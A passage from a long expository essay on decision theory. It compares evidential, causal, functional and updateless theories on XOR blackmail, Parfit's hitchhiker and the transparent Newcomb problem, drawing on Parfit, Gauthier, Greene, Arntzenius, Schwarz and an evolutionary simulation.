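Once the letter has arrived, an evidential agent needs to consider only the two cells that contain a letter. If she pays, she can infer that the house has no termites, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, she can infer that the house has termites, and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays, even though paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

Suppose that 10% of houses have termites, and consider 10,000 owners who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse. The predictor sends letters to the 9,000 payers without termites and the 1,000 refusers with termites. The evidential agent is right that payers do better among people who get letters, since they lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. But each group has 1,000 infested houses, and the payers who own them get no letter. When these owners are included, payers lose an average of $100,900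 and refusers lose an average of $100,000.

The original version has higher stakes. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. By the same method, an AI that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average, and one that would pay loses $100.2 million.

Self-knowledge doesn't help the evidential agent here, although Eells based his case for evidential two-boxing on it. The letter itself links the choice to the termites, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero.

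This makes the case a better objection to EDT than Newcomb's problem. David Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", or choosing acts because they are welcome signs. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis about EDT but think Newcomb's problem does not show this, since rival theories such as FDT also recommend taking one box. In the termite case, CDT and FDT both differ from EDT. Garrabrant used the same case in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* to answer a participant who thought that examples separating EDT from causal reasoning were hard to find.

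#### Why the others refuse

After reading the letter, a causal agent may think that she very probably has termites. Paying would not change that probability and would only cost her another $1,000, so she refuses.

Updateless agents refuse because they compare each policy's average cost across everyone, before any letter arrives. With a 10% chance of termites, a policy of paying costs $100,900 on average and a policy of refusing costs $100,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* in effect puts the first figure $100 higher, because its formula includes the $1,000 payment even when no letter comes, but refusing still costs less. An updateless evidential agent therefore refuses where an ordinary evidential agent pays, although both use only correlations. An ordinary evidential agent who foresaw the letter would pay up to $900 to bind herself to refuse.

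FDT also refuses, but Yudkowsky and Soares stress that it does so for different reasons than CDT. A CDT agent with termites imagines that if she paid, the letter would still have come, which would mean that a perfect predictor had erred. An FDT agent in the same position imagines that no letter would have come and that the termites would still be there.

Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma* to calling this blackmail, because the predictor threatens nothing and did not put the termites there. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case with a real threat. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent would pay. Evidential and causal agents pay, while FDT agents refuse and so are rarely blackmailed. If she wrongly starts the program for 0.09% of those who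 would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and FDT still recommends it. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and FDT recommends paying. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent pays, but refusing would then cost only $110.) Refusing prevents the harm here, whereas in XOR blackmail it prevents only the payment.

### Updateful FDT and the letter

An updateful agent that uses logical dependence can pay or refuse, depending on the order in which it updates and intervenes.

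If the agent intervenes before conditioning on the letter, it picks a column of the termite table and then discards the cell with no letter. Setting its output to "pay" leaves the sound house and a loss of $1,000, while "refuse" leaves the infested house and a loss of $1,000,000. It therefore pays, by the same comparison that the evidential agent makes. The agent knows that its output has no effect on the termites, but the output affects whether the letter is sent, and conditioning on the letter afterwards changes the probability of termites.

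If it updates first, it uses the letter to work out how likely the termites are. Call this probability *q*. The termites are not downstream of its output, so *q* stays the same for both options, while the letter can come or not:

Pay: −*q* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *q*) × $1,000

Refuse: −*q* × $1,000,000

Refusing is better by (1 − *q*) × $1,000. If the agent had thought it equally likely to pay or refuse, *q* is the original 10% and the advantage is $900. If it had given itself only a 1% chance of paying, *q* is about 92% and the advantage is $83. The advantage is zero only if the agent was certain that it would refuse. In that case the letter proves that there are termites, and with termites an agent whose output was "pay" would have received no letter and so would not have paid. The agent's expectations about itself can therefore shrink the advantage of refusing but never make paying better,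 whereas with visible boxes they could reverse which choice was better.

MacDermott and colleagues say that updateful FDT and EDT "intuitively disagree" about XOR blackmail. But their formula for updateful FDT, read literally, makes the agent pay, just as EDT does. This is because the formula intervenes before it conditions, and in their model the decision affects the decision rule, the rule affects the forecast, and the forecast affects the letter.

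MacDermott and colleagues' remark about the letter is true of an agent that updates first. But that agent also takes only the full box, unless it was nearly certain that it would take both, whereas they list updateful FDT as two-boxing. Their verdict on the full box therefore fits the other order.

Another procedure would give both answers. The agent could update on its observation first, then intervene both to set its output and to hold the observation fixed. In XOR blackmail, it would treat the letter as having arrived whichever output it considered, so its output would not change the probability of termites, and it would refuse to pay. In the transparent Newcomb problem, it would likewise treat the box as full and take both boxes. In the original Newcomb problem, it would still take one box, because it has not observed the contents. This procedure may be closer to what MacDermott and colleagues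 had in mind, but it requires a second intervention that their formula does not contain.

### The theories compared

The table below gives the verdicts in all four cases. The predictor follows the full-box rule in the full-box column and the empty-box rule in the empty-box column. The agents are sure they are not simulations but not certain in advance what they will do, and their policies are among the physical causes of the predictions.

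| Theory | Full box | Empty box | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | two-box | two-box | refuse | **pay** |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | refuse | refuse |
| Updateful FDT, intervening first | two-box | two-box | refuse | **pay** |
| Updateful FDT, updating first | **one-box**, unless nearly sure it would two-box | does the opposite of what it firmly expects | refuse | refuse |
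| Updateless EDT | **one-box** | **one-box** | **pay** | refuse |
| Updateless CDT | **one-box** | **one-box** | **pay** | refuse |
| FDT | **one-box** | **one-box** | **pay** | refuse |

EDT agrees in all of these cases with the version of updateful FDT that intervenes first. The two give different answers only in cases like the smoking lesion, where a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's decision procedure.

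The three updateless theories also agree throughout these cases, but they can disagree when the predictor bases its prediction on something older than the agent's policy. In the "retro blackmail" of Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has a copy of an AI's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the AI will pay. Soares and Fallenstein hold that an updateless causal agent would pay, because nothing it does now can affect what the researcher learns from the old code, while an agent that also uses logical dependence would refuse. In Barnett's version of the causal theory, where an AI's policy begins with its original source code, the AI would refuse too.

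The full-box column tests whether an agent treats what it sees as depending on its choice. An agent can do this by judging policies from before the observation, or by updating on the observation and then still treating the contents as depending on its choice. One-boxing on a full box therefore does not show that an agent is updateless.

Those two methods differ in the empty-box column. An updateless agent gives the same answer whatever it expects itself to do, while the answer of an agent that updates first depends on that expectation.

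Counterfactual mugging tests updatelessness on its own. Since the coin doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure, the only reason to pay is the payoff in a case the agent knows did not happen. An agent that uses logical dependence but updates on the coin's result refuses to pay, while an updateless causal agent pays without using logical dependence.

XOR blackmail tests whether an agent mistakes a correlation created by its observation for a way of influencing the world. Refusing to pay does not show that an agent is updateless, because CDT agents also refuse. Agents that pay treat their choice as relevant to whether the letter is sent, but then take the letter as given and infer from it and their choice whether there are termites.

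## Parfit's hitchhiker after the rescue

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that leaving the thousand dollars when you can see that the other box is full is the same choice as paying a driver who has already brought you out of the desert. Many people find paying the driver much more natural, so the comparison could make one-boxing seem more reasonable. The hitchhiker case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though Parfit drew a different lesson from it.

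### Parfit's desert

Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He promises a great reward for a lift, but he can pay it only once he gets home. He is a hopeless liar, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He knows that he is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him. So he knows he would break his promise, and the stranger can tell and leaves him in the desert.

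Deciding to keep the promise would save the hitchhiker, but Parfit answers that nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. If the hitchhiker can decide to pay, then he does not believe that he is never self-denying.

The case is about what Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory. According to this theory, each person's one supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible, and it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. The traveller is never self-denying, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him, yet he would do better if he were trustworthy. Parfit calls the theory "indirectly self-defeating" for such people, but he doesn't think this refutes it. Under the theory, the traveller should make himself trustworthy if he can, because that would be better for him, and he is not required to be never self-denying.

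Suppose the hitchhiker makes himself trustworthy, gets his lift and hands over the reward. According to the Self-interest Theory, becoming trustworthy was rational but paying is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and argues that any good theory has to allow it. He gives the example of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber can only flee. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though the way he acts under its influence is irrational.

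Parfit argues that showing it was rational to become someone who would pay the driver is not enough to show that paying is rational. He does not conclude that paying is irrational. He allows that there may be other grounds for keeping such promises, and later in the book he rejects the Self-interest Theory.

### Gauthier on dispositions

Gauthier argued for that inference. MacIntosh writes in *Two Gauthiers?* that the main argument of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to treat similar people morally, because having it benefits a person most, and that it is then rational to act on it. On this view, a traveller who sensibly made herself trustworthy also acts rationally when she pays.

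In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier tells a similar story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a week after that, and both would gain by harvesting together. The farmer with the later crops will help only if she expects help in return. But the other is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by returning the favour. He can't sincerely assure her of his help if he believes he will have sufficient reason to withhold it. He could sincerely assure her and later break his word, but he can't plan to do both. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it makes possible, including other people's help, and not only by the acts it selects.

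Gauthier's test is that acting on an intention must not leave an agent worse off than if she had never formed it. The hitchhiker's paying passes this test, since it is much better than dying in the desert. She should pay in full even if she learns that the driver would have accepted half. But suppose she learns that a second car was a minute behind and would have taken her for free. Under Gauthier's test she may then keep the money, whereas an updateless agent would still pay if the driver took only people who would pay even after learning about the second car.

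Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that a disposition can be useful at one time and harmful at another, which makes Gauthier's principle hard to state. He considers three versions. It might be rational to act on a disposition if:

- when you acquired it, you reasonably believed that it would make your life go better;
- you now have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better;
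- you have reason to believe that having it is making your life go better now.

The first two versions support paying the driver, but the third does not, because once the traveller is in town, her trustworthiness has already got her the ride and now only costs her money.

Parfit argues that Gauthier needs the third version. Suppose you share an island with someone who keeps threatening to blow you both up unless you obey him, and who always carries out his threats. You train yourself to ignore threats, which frees you and at some point saves your life. Then, in a lapse, he threatens to set off the bomb unless you hand over a coconut. According to the first two versions, it is rational to refuse and die. The third avoids this, but it also makes it rational to break a promise whenever you could do so secretly and to your advantage. An updateless agent might also refuse if such lapses were rare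 enough, so the example raises the same difficulty for updateless theories as Bomb.

Gauthier also argued, in a discussion of nuclear deterrence, that anyone who accepts a policy must accept the acts it requires. Parfit answers that advantageous policies of this kind require only an intention or a disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. On this view, the hitchhiker's willingness to pay gets her the ride, and the payment contributes nothing. Whether that is right depends on what the driver detects.

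### The modern version

In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town. She cannot enforce payment, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Death in the desert counts as a loss of $1,000,000. If the traveller knows what she would do in town, the expected results are:

Would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Would refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

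Being willing to pay is therefore worth $979,010 on average, and it would be worthwhile for any fee below about $989,900. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that even a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces could change the traveller's chance of survival by enough to justify the fee. With a $1,000 fee, an accuracy above about 50.03% is enough.

When the traveller reaches the cash machine, the theories disagree as they do when the agent sees a full box. Evidential and causal agents refuse to pay, because they are already safe. FDT agents and updateless agents pay. Updateful FDT refuses if it intervenes before updating, but usually pays if it updates first.

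Evidential and causal agents in the desert can foresee that they would refuse to pay once rescued. They can't honestly say they would pay, so the driver usually leaves them there.

### How exact the equivalence is

Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem. The driver in effect follows the full-box rule, providing something worth $1,000,000 if she predicts the traveller will give up $1,000 in town. One can check the claim by adding $1,001,000 to every result in the hitchhiker problem, which doesn't change the differences between them.

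| Hitchhiker | Result | Result plus $1,001,000 | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, pays | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | Full box, one-box |
| Rescued, refuses | $0 | $1,001,000 | Full box, two-box |
| Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | Empty box, two-box |
| No counterpart | – | – | Empty box, one-box ($0) |

The averages also match once $1,001,000 is added to the hitchhiker's payoffs. His average of −$10,990 becomes $990,010, the value of the reciprocating policy under the full-box rule, and his average of −$990,000 becomes $11,000, the value of always two-boxing. With this adjustment, the two problems have the same payoffs as long as the agent with visible boxes takes both when Box B is empty.

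The hitchhiker problem has no equivalent of the last row, because a traveller left in the desert has no further choice to make. She has only two policies, paying or refusing once rescued, while the agent with visible boxes has four. A driver therefore cannot follow the empty-box rule or the whatever-is-seen rule. Someone who thinks the traveller should pay has a reason to leave the thousand beside a full box, but that view alone gives them no reason to take only an empty box, or to take Left in Bomb.

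A traveller left in the desert never gets to choose whether to pay, so the traveller also cannot make every forecast false, as the defiant agent could. If the driver forecasts "this person will not pay me" and drives away, the forecast comes true even if the traveller would have paid after a rescue. A driver who abandoned everyone would therefore never be wrong. As with a predictor who rarely fills the box, we learn little from a perfect record unless we also know how the driver treats people who would have paid.

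The two problems also differ in timing. The traveller hears the offer before the driver judges her, so even a causal agent can influence that judgement, perhaps by handing over a valuable ring as security. This is why the Self-interest Theory can imply that Parfit's traveller should become trustworthy. An agent with visible boxes may first hear of the game after the predictor has filled Box B or left it empty, and by then a causal agent sees no benefit in binding herself.

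A driver who reads faces also doesn't have to simulate anyone, so a traveller at a cash machine has much less reason to suspect that she is a simulation than an agent in front of a full box does.

### Reading a face and predicting an act

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the driver as someone who detects lies, but when they compare her with Newcomb's predictor, they describe her as predicting what the traveller will do. A lie detector responds to what the traveller believes or intends in the desert. If the traveller later changes her mind, the detector could have been right that she was sincere, but a prediction that she would pay would have been wrong.

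The table shows the average results for four kinds of traveller, when the driver is 99% accurate at one task or the other.

| Traveller | Driver detects sincerity | Driver predicts the act |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, would pay | −$10,990 | −$10,990 |
| Sincere, would refuse | **−$10,000** | −$990,000 |
| Insincere, would pay | −$990,010 | −$10,990 |
| Insincere, would refuse | −$990,000 | −$990,000 |

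If the driver has a lie detector, the traveller does best if she sincerely expects to pay and then refuses. But she cannot plan this, for the reason Gauthier gives about the farmers. It can happen only if she changes her mind or was wrong about what she would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that agents are clever enough to know what they would do in town, which rules out the two middle rows and makes the two kinds of driver give the same results. The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that, to answer the driver honestly, the traveller runs a model of her own future decision. The driver reads the answer in her face, so in effect she makes the prediction herself. Arbital adds that the driver can ask whether she has really thought it through, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing she will probably think another in the city. These questions make it harder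 for a traveller to be sincere simply by not having considered what she will do.

The willingness to pay is well worth having even if her self-knowledge is imperfect. Suppose her belief about what she would do is right 90% of the time, whichever kind of person she is. The lie detector then correctly identifies payers and refusers 89.2% of the time. On average, payers lose $108,892 and refusers lose $892,000.

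The difference matters more if her sincerity doesn't depend on whether she would actually pay. Suppose a hypnotist has convinced her that she will pay, and would have done so whatever kind of person she was. The driver detects her sincerity and takes her to town, where she learns about the hypnosis. Her choice at the cash machine has no effect on whether she got the ride. A policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average and a policy of paying costs $10,990, so FDT and updateless agents refuse, as evidential and causal agents do.

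In the hypnosis case, Parfit is clearly right that the payment is a side effect, since the intention alone gets her the ride. In the ordinary case, she can form the intention only because she foresees that she will pay. A causal theorist can accept this and still call the payment a side effect, because the payment does not cause her to foresee it. Someone who accepts logical dependence would say the payment is more than a side effect, because her forecast in the desert and her act in town both result from the same decision procedure.

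### Paying the driver but taking both boxes

Some philosophers think that one should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two reasons why intuitions about the cases differ. The vivid image in the transparent Newcomb problem is the money in the second box, while in the hitchhiker problem it is death in the desert. The hitchhiker problem also has moral overtones, since a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. They conclude that we should not put much faith in intuitions that depend so much on framing.

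The first explanation describes a framing effect, because a more vivid description doesn't change the payoffs. The second rests on a real difference between the cases, since many people accept a promise and a debt of gratitude as reasons to pay, and neither is present with the boxes. If breaking her word would trouble the traveller more than losing $1,000, then paying is the better choice even under evidential and causal decision theory. She can therefore pay the driver and take both boxes without contradicting herself.

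Reputation could have the same effect. Suppose refusing now would mark her as a refuser if she were ever stranded again. Being known as a payer would then be worth $979,010, so a 0.11% chance of needing another rescue would justify paying the $1,000 fee.

Decision theorists usually exclude moral reasons to pay. Arbital acknowledges that the reader might keep a promise out of honesty, but considers what would happen to an ideal selfish agent. Gauthier speaks of "assurances" to avoid the moral associations of promising. But it is better to remove the moral reason from the story, because telling people to ignore it may not stop it from influencing their intuitions.

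Suppose the driver is an unconscious machine and the traveller makes no promise. The machine takes her to town only if it predicts that she will then burn $1,000 in the street, and it breaks down for good when they arrive. Nobody receives the money, nobody is watching and she owes nobody any thanks. If the machine is 99% accurate, the expected losses are still $10,990 and $990,000, and each theory gives the same advice as before. Some people who would gladly pay a human driver will probably be unwilling to burn the money. If so, their original intuition came largely from the promise or from gratitude, and gives little support to one-boxing. Others may still want to burn it, because they want to be able to make a resolution and keep it when their life depends on having made it.

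We can also add a moral reason to the box case. Suppose the predictor put her own savings in Box B because she trusted you to leave the thousand she needs for rent. Taking both boxes now seems much worse, though each choice pays you the same as before.

The appeal of keeping a commitment may not depend entirely on owing something to another person. Schwarz reports that when he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of those who would take one box in the original problem agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent. Few of them were evidentialists, and they argued from the value of committing oneself. This evidence comes from a single class and covers only students who already favoured one-boxing, so it doesn't show how common the view is.

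## Is it rational to leave the visible thousand dollars?

As before, the predictor follows the full-box rule and is right 99% of the time. Both sides accept that agents who would leave the thousand usually find Box B full, and that anyone who sees that it is full gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They disagree about which of these facts should guide the choice. Defenders of one-boxing have argued from the value of commitment, the value of information and the wealth of one-boxers.

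### What it is rational to bind oneself to do

Schwarz's students favoured one-boxing because committing to it makes a full box likely. Spelled out, their argument is:

1. Before the predictor acts, it is rational to bind oneself to leave the thousand if Box B turns out to be full.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to perform that act unbound.
3. So it is rational to leave the thousand beside a full box, even for someone who never bound themselves.

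Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that binding yourself in advance to one-box is rational, and evidential and causal agents would both pay up to $979,010 for the chance to do so. As Schwarz describes it, though, someone who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that is sure to one-box. An automaton has no decision to make, so its behaviour doesn't show what someone who can still choose should do.

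Before the prediction, binding oneself to leave the thousand raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, but leaving it afterwards has no effect on the box and costs $1,000. The benefit of binding oneself therefore doesn't show that leaving the money is rational. Parfit found the same gap in Gauthier's argument that if a disposition is worth acquiring, it is rational to act on it.

A defender needs a principle to close this gap, and Greene shows that one is hard to state. Gauthier's early version, as Greene restates it, tells an agent to do something now if its best plan at some earlier time included doing it. But the earlier time could be before the prediction, when the best plan was to one-box, or just after it, when the best plan was to take both. For Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", the earlier time is when it actually made a resolution. If it first hears of the game with the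 boxes already in front of it, it has made no resolution, so it takes both.

Under Meacham's rule, the agent follows the plan that looked best by its initial beliefs, so it doesn't need to have made a resolution beforehand. Greene objects that a causal agent using this rule would need to know what time it is, because with no evidence it can't tell whether the prediction has been made yet. Planning to one-box on a full box gains $979,010 on average if the prediction is still to come, but loses up to $1,000 if it has already been made. The plan is therefore sure to be better only if the agent thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the prediction is still to come, and it is hard to say what probability an agent with no evidence should give that. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on the order of events.

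If an agent should always act as it would have bound itself in advance to act, it should leave the thousand. But someone who doubts that one-boxing is rational will doubt that principle for the same reason.

### Free information

An evidential agent averages $990,000 if Box B is closed and $11,000 if it is open, so a free look costs it $979,000. This suggests another argument:

1. When Box B is closed, it is rational to one-box.
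2. A rational agent should not expect free information to leave it worse off.
3. An agent who one-boxes when the box is closed, but would take both on seeing it full, should expect a look to leave it much worse off.
4. So it is rational to leave the thousand after seeing that Box B is full.

In *No Regrets* (2007, in print 2008), Arntzenius defends Weak Desire Reflection, a principle much like the one about free information. Under this principle, if all that will happen between now and tomorrow is that you learn something, how much you want an option today should equal how much you expect, on average, to want it tomorrow. He imagines a friend who shares your beliefs and desires and then learns something more. She isn't allowed to tell you what she has learned, but she can advise you. He argues that you should surely take her advice, and that your better-informed future self is like this friend.

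Arntzenius shows that evidential agents violate the principle. In his version of the original problem, the sure prize is $1, the possible prize is $10 and the predictor is 90% reliable. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes before anyone reads what she typed. She doesn't fully trust her memory of her choice. Before looking, she values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2. After looking, she will value two-boxing at $1 more than one-boxing, whatever she sees. If she thinks she is equally likely to have typed either choice, she expects that she will value one-boxing at $5 on average and two-boxing at $6. So she can foresee wishing she had typed the choice she now thinks is worse.

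But Arntzenius draws the opposite conclusion from defenders of one-boxing, because a causal agent satisfies the principle by taking both boxes before and after looking. It averages $11,000 either way, so looking costs it nothing. The argument for one-boxing therefore depends on its first premise, that one should one-box when Box B is closed, and causal theorists reject that premise. Greene makes a similar point about a principle of Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, which tells people to choose whatever they can infer they would choose with full information. If someone also thinks the contents must not depend causally on the act, the principle requires only that their advice be the same for open and closed boxes.

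A friend who looked into the closed box would advise you to take both boxes, whatever she saw. A one-boxer has to say that this advice is bad because a predictor who foresaw that you would follow it would probably leave the closed box empty.

An evidential theorist can keep the first premise and reject the principle about information. Isaacs and Levinstein consider an evidential agent who pays $1 to keep the contents hidden. They find this less damaging to evidential decision theory than it looks, because paying prevents the agent from later doing what it now thinks is a mistake. On this view, the harm comes from how the agent would respond to the information.

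That seems right, and it weakens the principle for everyone, because even an updateless agent can lose by looking. Under the whatever-is-seen rule with two separate forecasts, its best policy averages $980,100, so it would pay up to $9,900 to keep the box closed. Free information is harmless when nobody has acted on a forecast of how you would use it, but in these problems the predictor has already done so.

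### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers have more money:

1. Agents who would leave the thousand beside a full box predictably end up richer than agents who would take both.
2. These agents all want only money.
3. If one way of choosing predictably gets people more of what they want than another does, it is the more rational way to choose.
4. So it is rational to leave the thousand.

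Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, replied that the predictor rewards a choice that is still irrational. Greene points out that the predictor rewards one-boxing whether or not it is irrational. If every philosopher came to think it rational, the same people would still find the million. The reply would therefore be false if it meant, as people sometimes think, that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. Greene reads Gibbard and Harper as claiming only that the predicted choice earns the money and is irrational. This claim is consistent, but it doesn't show that the choice is irrational. To show that, causal theorists rely on the extra $1,000 that two-boxing would bring.

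Arntzenius turns the argument from wealth against the evidential theorists who use it, with an example in which causal agents end up richer. The example, which Meacham borrowed, involves bets on baseball games, 90% of which the Yankees win. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. The predictor has told Mary whether she will win her bet. If she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2, and if she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1. As an evidential agent, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal agent always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

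The example is a weaker objection to updateless theories. An updateless agent uses its beliefs from before the announcement to compare always backing the Yankees with always backing the Red Sox, so it too backs the Yankees.

Arntzenius imagines a predictor who rewards people who, "insanely", take only one box after seeing what is in both. These people foreseeably end up richer than evidential and causal agents, but he thinks this hardly shows that they are more rational. Someone who doesn't already find one-boxing insane has no reason to agree. Still, evidential theorists can't easily dismiss the example, since they also argue against causal decision theory on the grounds that its followers foreseeably end up poorer.

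#### Comparing people who face the same choice

Schwarz objects that comparing agents' wealth is relevant only if they all face the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group's better meal is no evidence for CDT. With visible boxes, a one-boxer usually chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and a two-boxer between nothing and $1,000. Among people who see the same contents, those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

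In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes a related point about blackmail victims, whom FDT tells not to pay. They have already received the threat, so escaping it isn't one of their options. An agent in front of a full box likewise can't choose whether the box is full. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, also implies that an agent who is certain of what each choice will bring should take the visible thousand.

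The dinner isn't a close parallel, though. The host sets the menu by which theory the guests have endorsed, and what they would order doesn't affect it. The predictor offers people different choices because of what they would do if given one of those choices. Schwarz can reply that they still face different choices, whatever the reason. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops this kind of reply through a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. On a simple application of this standard to visible boxes, a one-boxer gets no credit for the million, since she could have had it whether or not she took the $1,000, and she passes up the $1,000.

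#### Worlds that punish one-boxers

Whether one-boxers end up richer also depends on the world they live in. In the 2026 post against FDT, Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. An earlier post, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, describes a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT.

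Greene has a good answer to these two cases. A fair test must not reward or punish people for the theory they use, except through what that theory leads them to do. Otherwise we would have to call a flu treatment ineffective because someone poisoned all the patients who received it.

Another of Bentham's Bulldog's examples is harder to exclude because its predictor rewards behaviour, as the usual one does. This second predictor puts a million dollars in a box for anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. For the version with visible boxes, suppose an agent expects to play one such game and also to meet a predictor who pays a million to anyone who would take both boxes on seeing Box B full. If both predictors are 99% accurate, one-boxing only on a full box earns an average of $990,010 from the game and $10,000 from the second predictor, or $1,000,010 in total. Always two-boxing earns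 $11,000 and $990,000, or $1,001,000 in total, so an updateless agent would always two-box. The example shows that the most profitable policy depends on which games the agent will play, but not that choosing that policy makes anyone poorer.

### Acts and theories as different experiments

According to Greene, the two sides disagree because they have different experiments in mind. In an experiment, a scientist varies one thing, such as the treatment in a drug trial, and records what happens to another, such as the disease. In the transparent Newcomb problem, we record the money, but we could vary either the agent's act or the theory the agent uses to decide.

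| The experimenter assigns | When | One-boxing on a full box or following a theory that recommends it | Two-boxing or following a theory that recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| an act | after the agent sees a full box | $1,000,000 | **$1,001,000** |
| an act | after the agent sees an empty box | $0 | **$1,000** |
| a theory | before the prediction | **$990,010** | $11,000 |

An experimenter who assigns acts has to hold the prediction fixed, because acts don't affect it. Everyone assigned to two-box then gets $1,000 more than they would by one-boxing. An experimenter who assigns theories before the predictor examines anyone has to let the prediction change, because the predictor responds to how agents decide. Agents with a one-boxing theory then do much better. Both results are correct and both concern ordinary causal effects, so the two sides can agree about every payoff. Greene therefore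 thinks someone can one-box and still accept the general aims of CDT. Greene adds that people who consider only acts will be baffled that intelligent people would leave the thousand, and gives Arntzenius's word "insane" as an example.

This explains the disagreement but leaves open which experiment measures rationality. Greene prefers the one that varies theories. Greene argues that ignorance, weakness and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, and it would be odd if rationality did too. If we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, the people who do best should be the most rational. A causal theorist can reply that rationality is no obstacle to an agent who sees a million dollars, since it gets that agent another thousand. Greene accepts this position as consistent, provided its supporters admit that rational agents will end up poorer.

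Assigning theories also gives a more exact test than observing who is rich. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the wealth argument really favours EDT, because in the smoking lesion problem evidential agents smoke less than other people and so have better health on average. But if an experimenter assigned theories at random, the lesion would be equally common in every group, so the evidential group would give up the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. His own measure, like Greene's, is how people would fare if someone imposed a theory on a whole population, perhaps through education.

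FDT fails this test in at least one case, which Schwarz calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. If an experimenter had assigned him CDT at birth, he would have existed anyway and had a better life.

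Greene's test also gives one-boxers no advantage when the predictor acts before the agent is born. In Greene's view, such a case tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality. The test therefore supports one-boxing on a full box only when the predictor examines an agent that already exists.

### Letting the theories compete

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, wanted to settle the question by experiment rather than philosophical argument, and simulated 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. In each generation, every agent played 100 rounds of the transparent Newcomb problem against a predictor using the full-box rule. The program then copied 1% of the agents and removed 1%, with high winners more likely to be copied and low winners more likely to be removed. It also reassigned 0.1% of the agents to a random type so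 that neither theory could disappear permanently. Topper left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity.

In the first run, the prizes were 10,000 and 1,000 and the predictor was 99% accurate. FDT agents quickly took over. The population after 200 generations was much the same even when all the agents started with CDT. This is to be expected, because an FDT agent averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per round, while a CDT agent averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. The program was therefore about nine times as likely to copy a given FDT agent as a given CDT agent.

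Topper then chose the prizes at random, from 1 to 1,000,000, and the accuracy at random, from 50% to 100%. FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%. One might read this as three wins and three failures, but FDT doesn't always one-box. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, FDT leaves the smaller prize only when

smaller prize / larger prize < 2 − 1/*p*

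When the predictor is 68.9% accurate, FDT agents take one box only if the smaller prize is less than about 55% of the larger one. Otherwise they take both boxes, as CDT agents do, and earn the same. If both prizes come from the same uniform distribution, FDT agents one-box in about 61% of the possible settings, so it is not surprising that they did so in three of the six runs.

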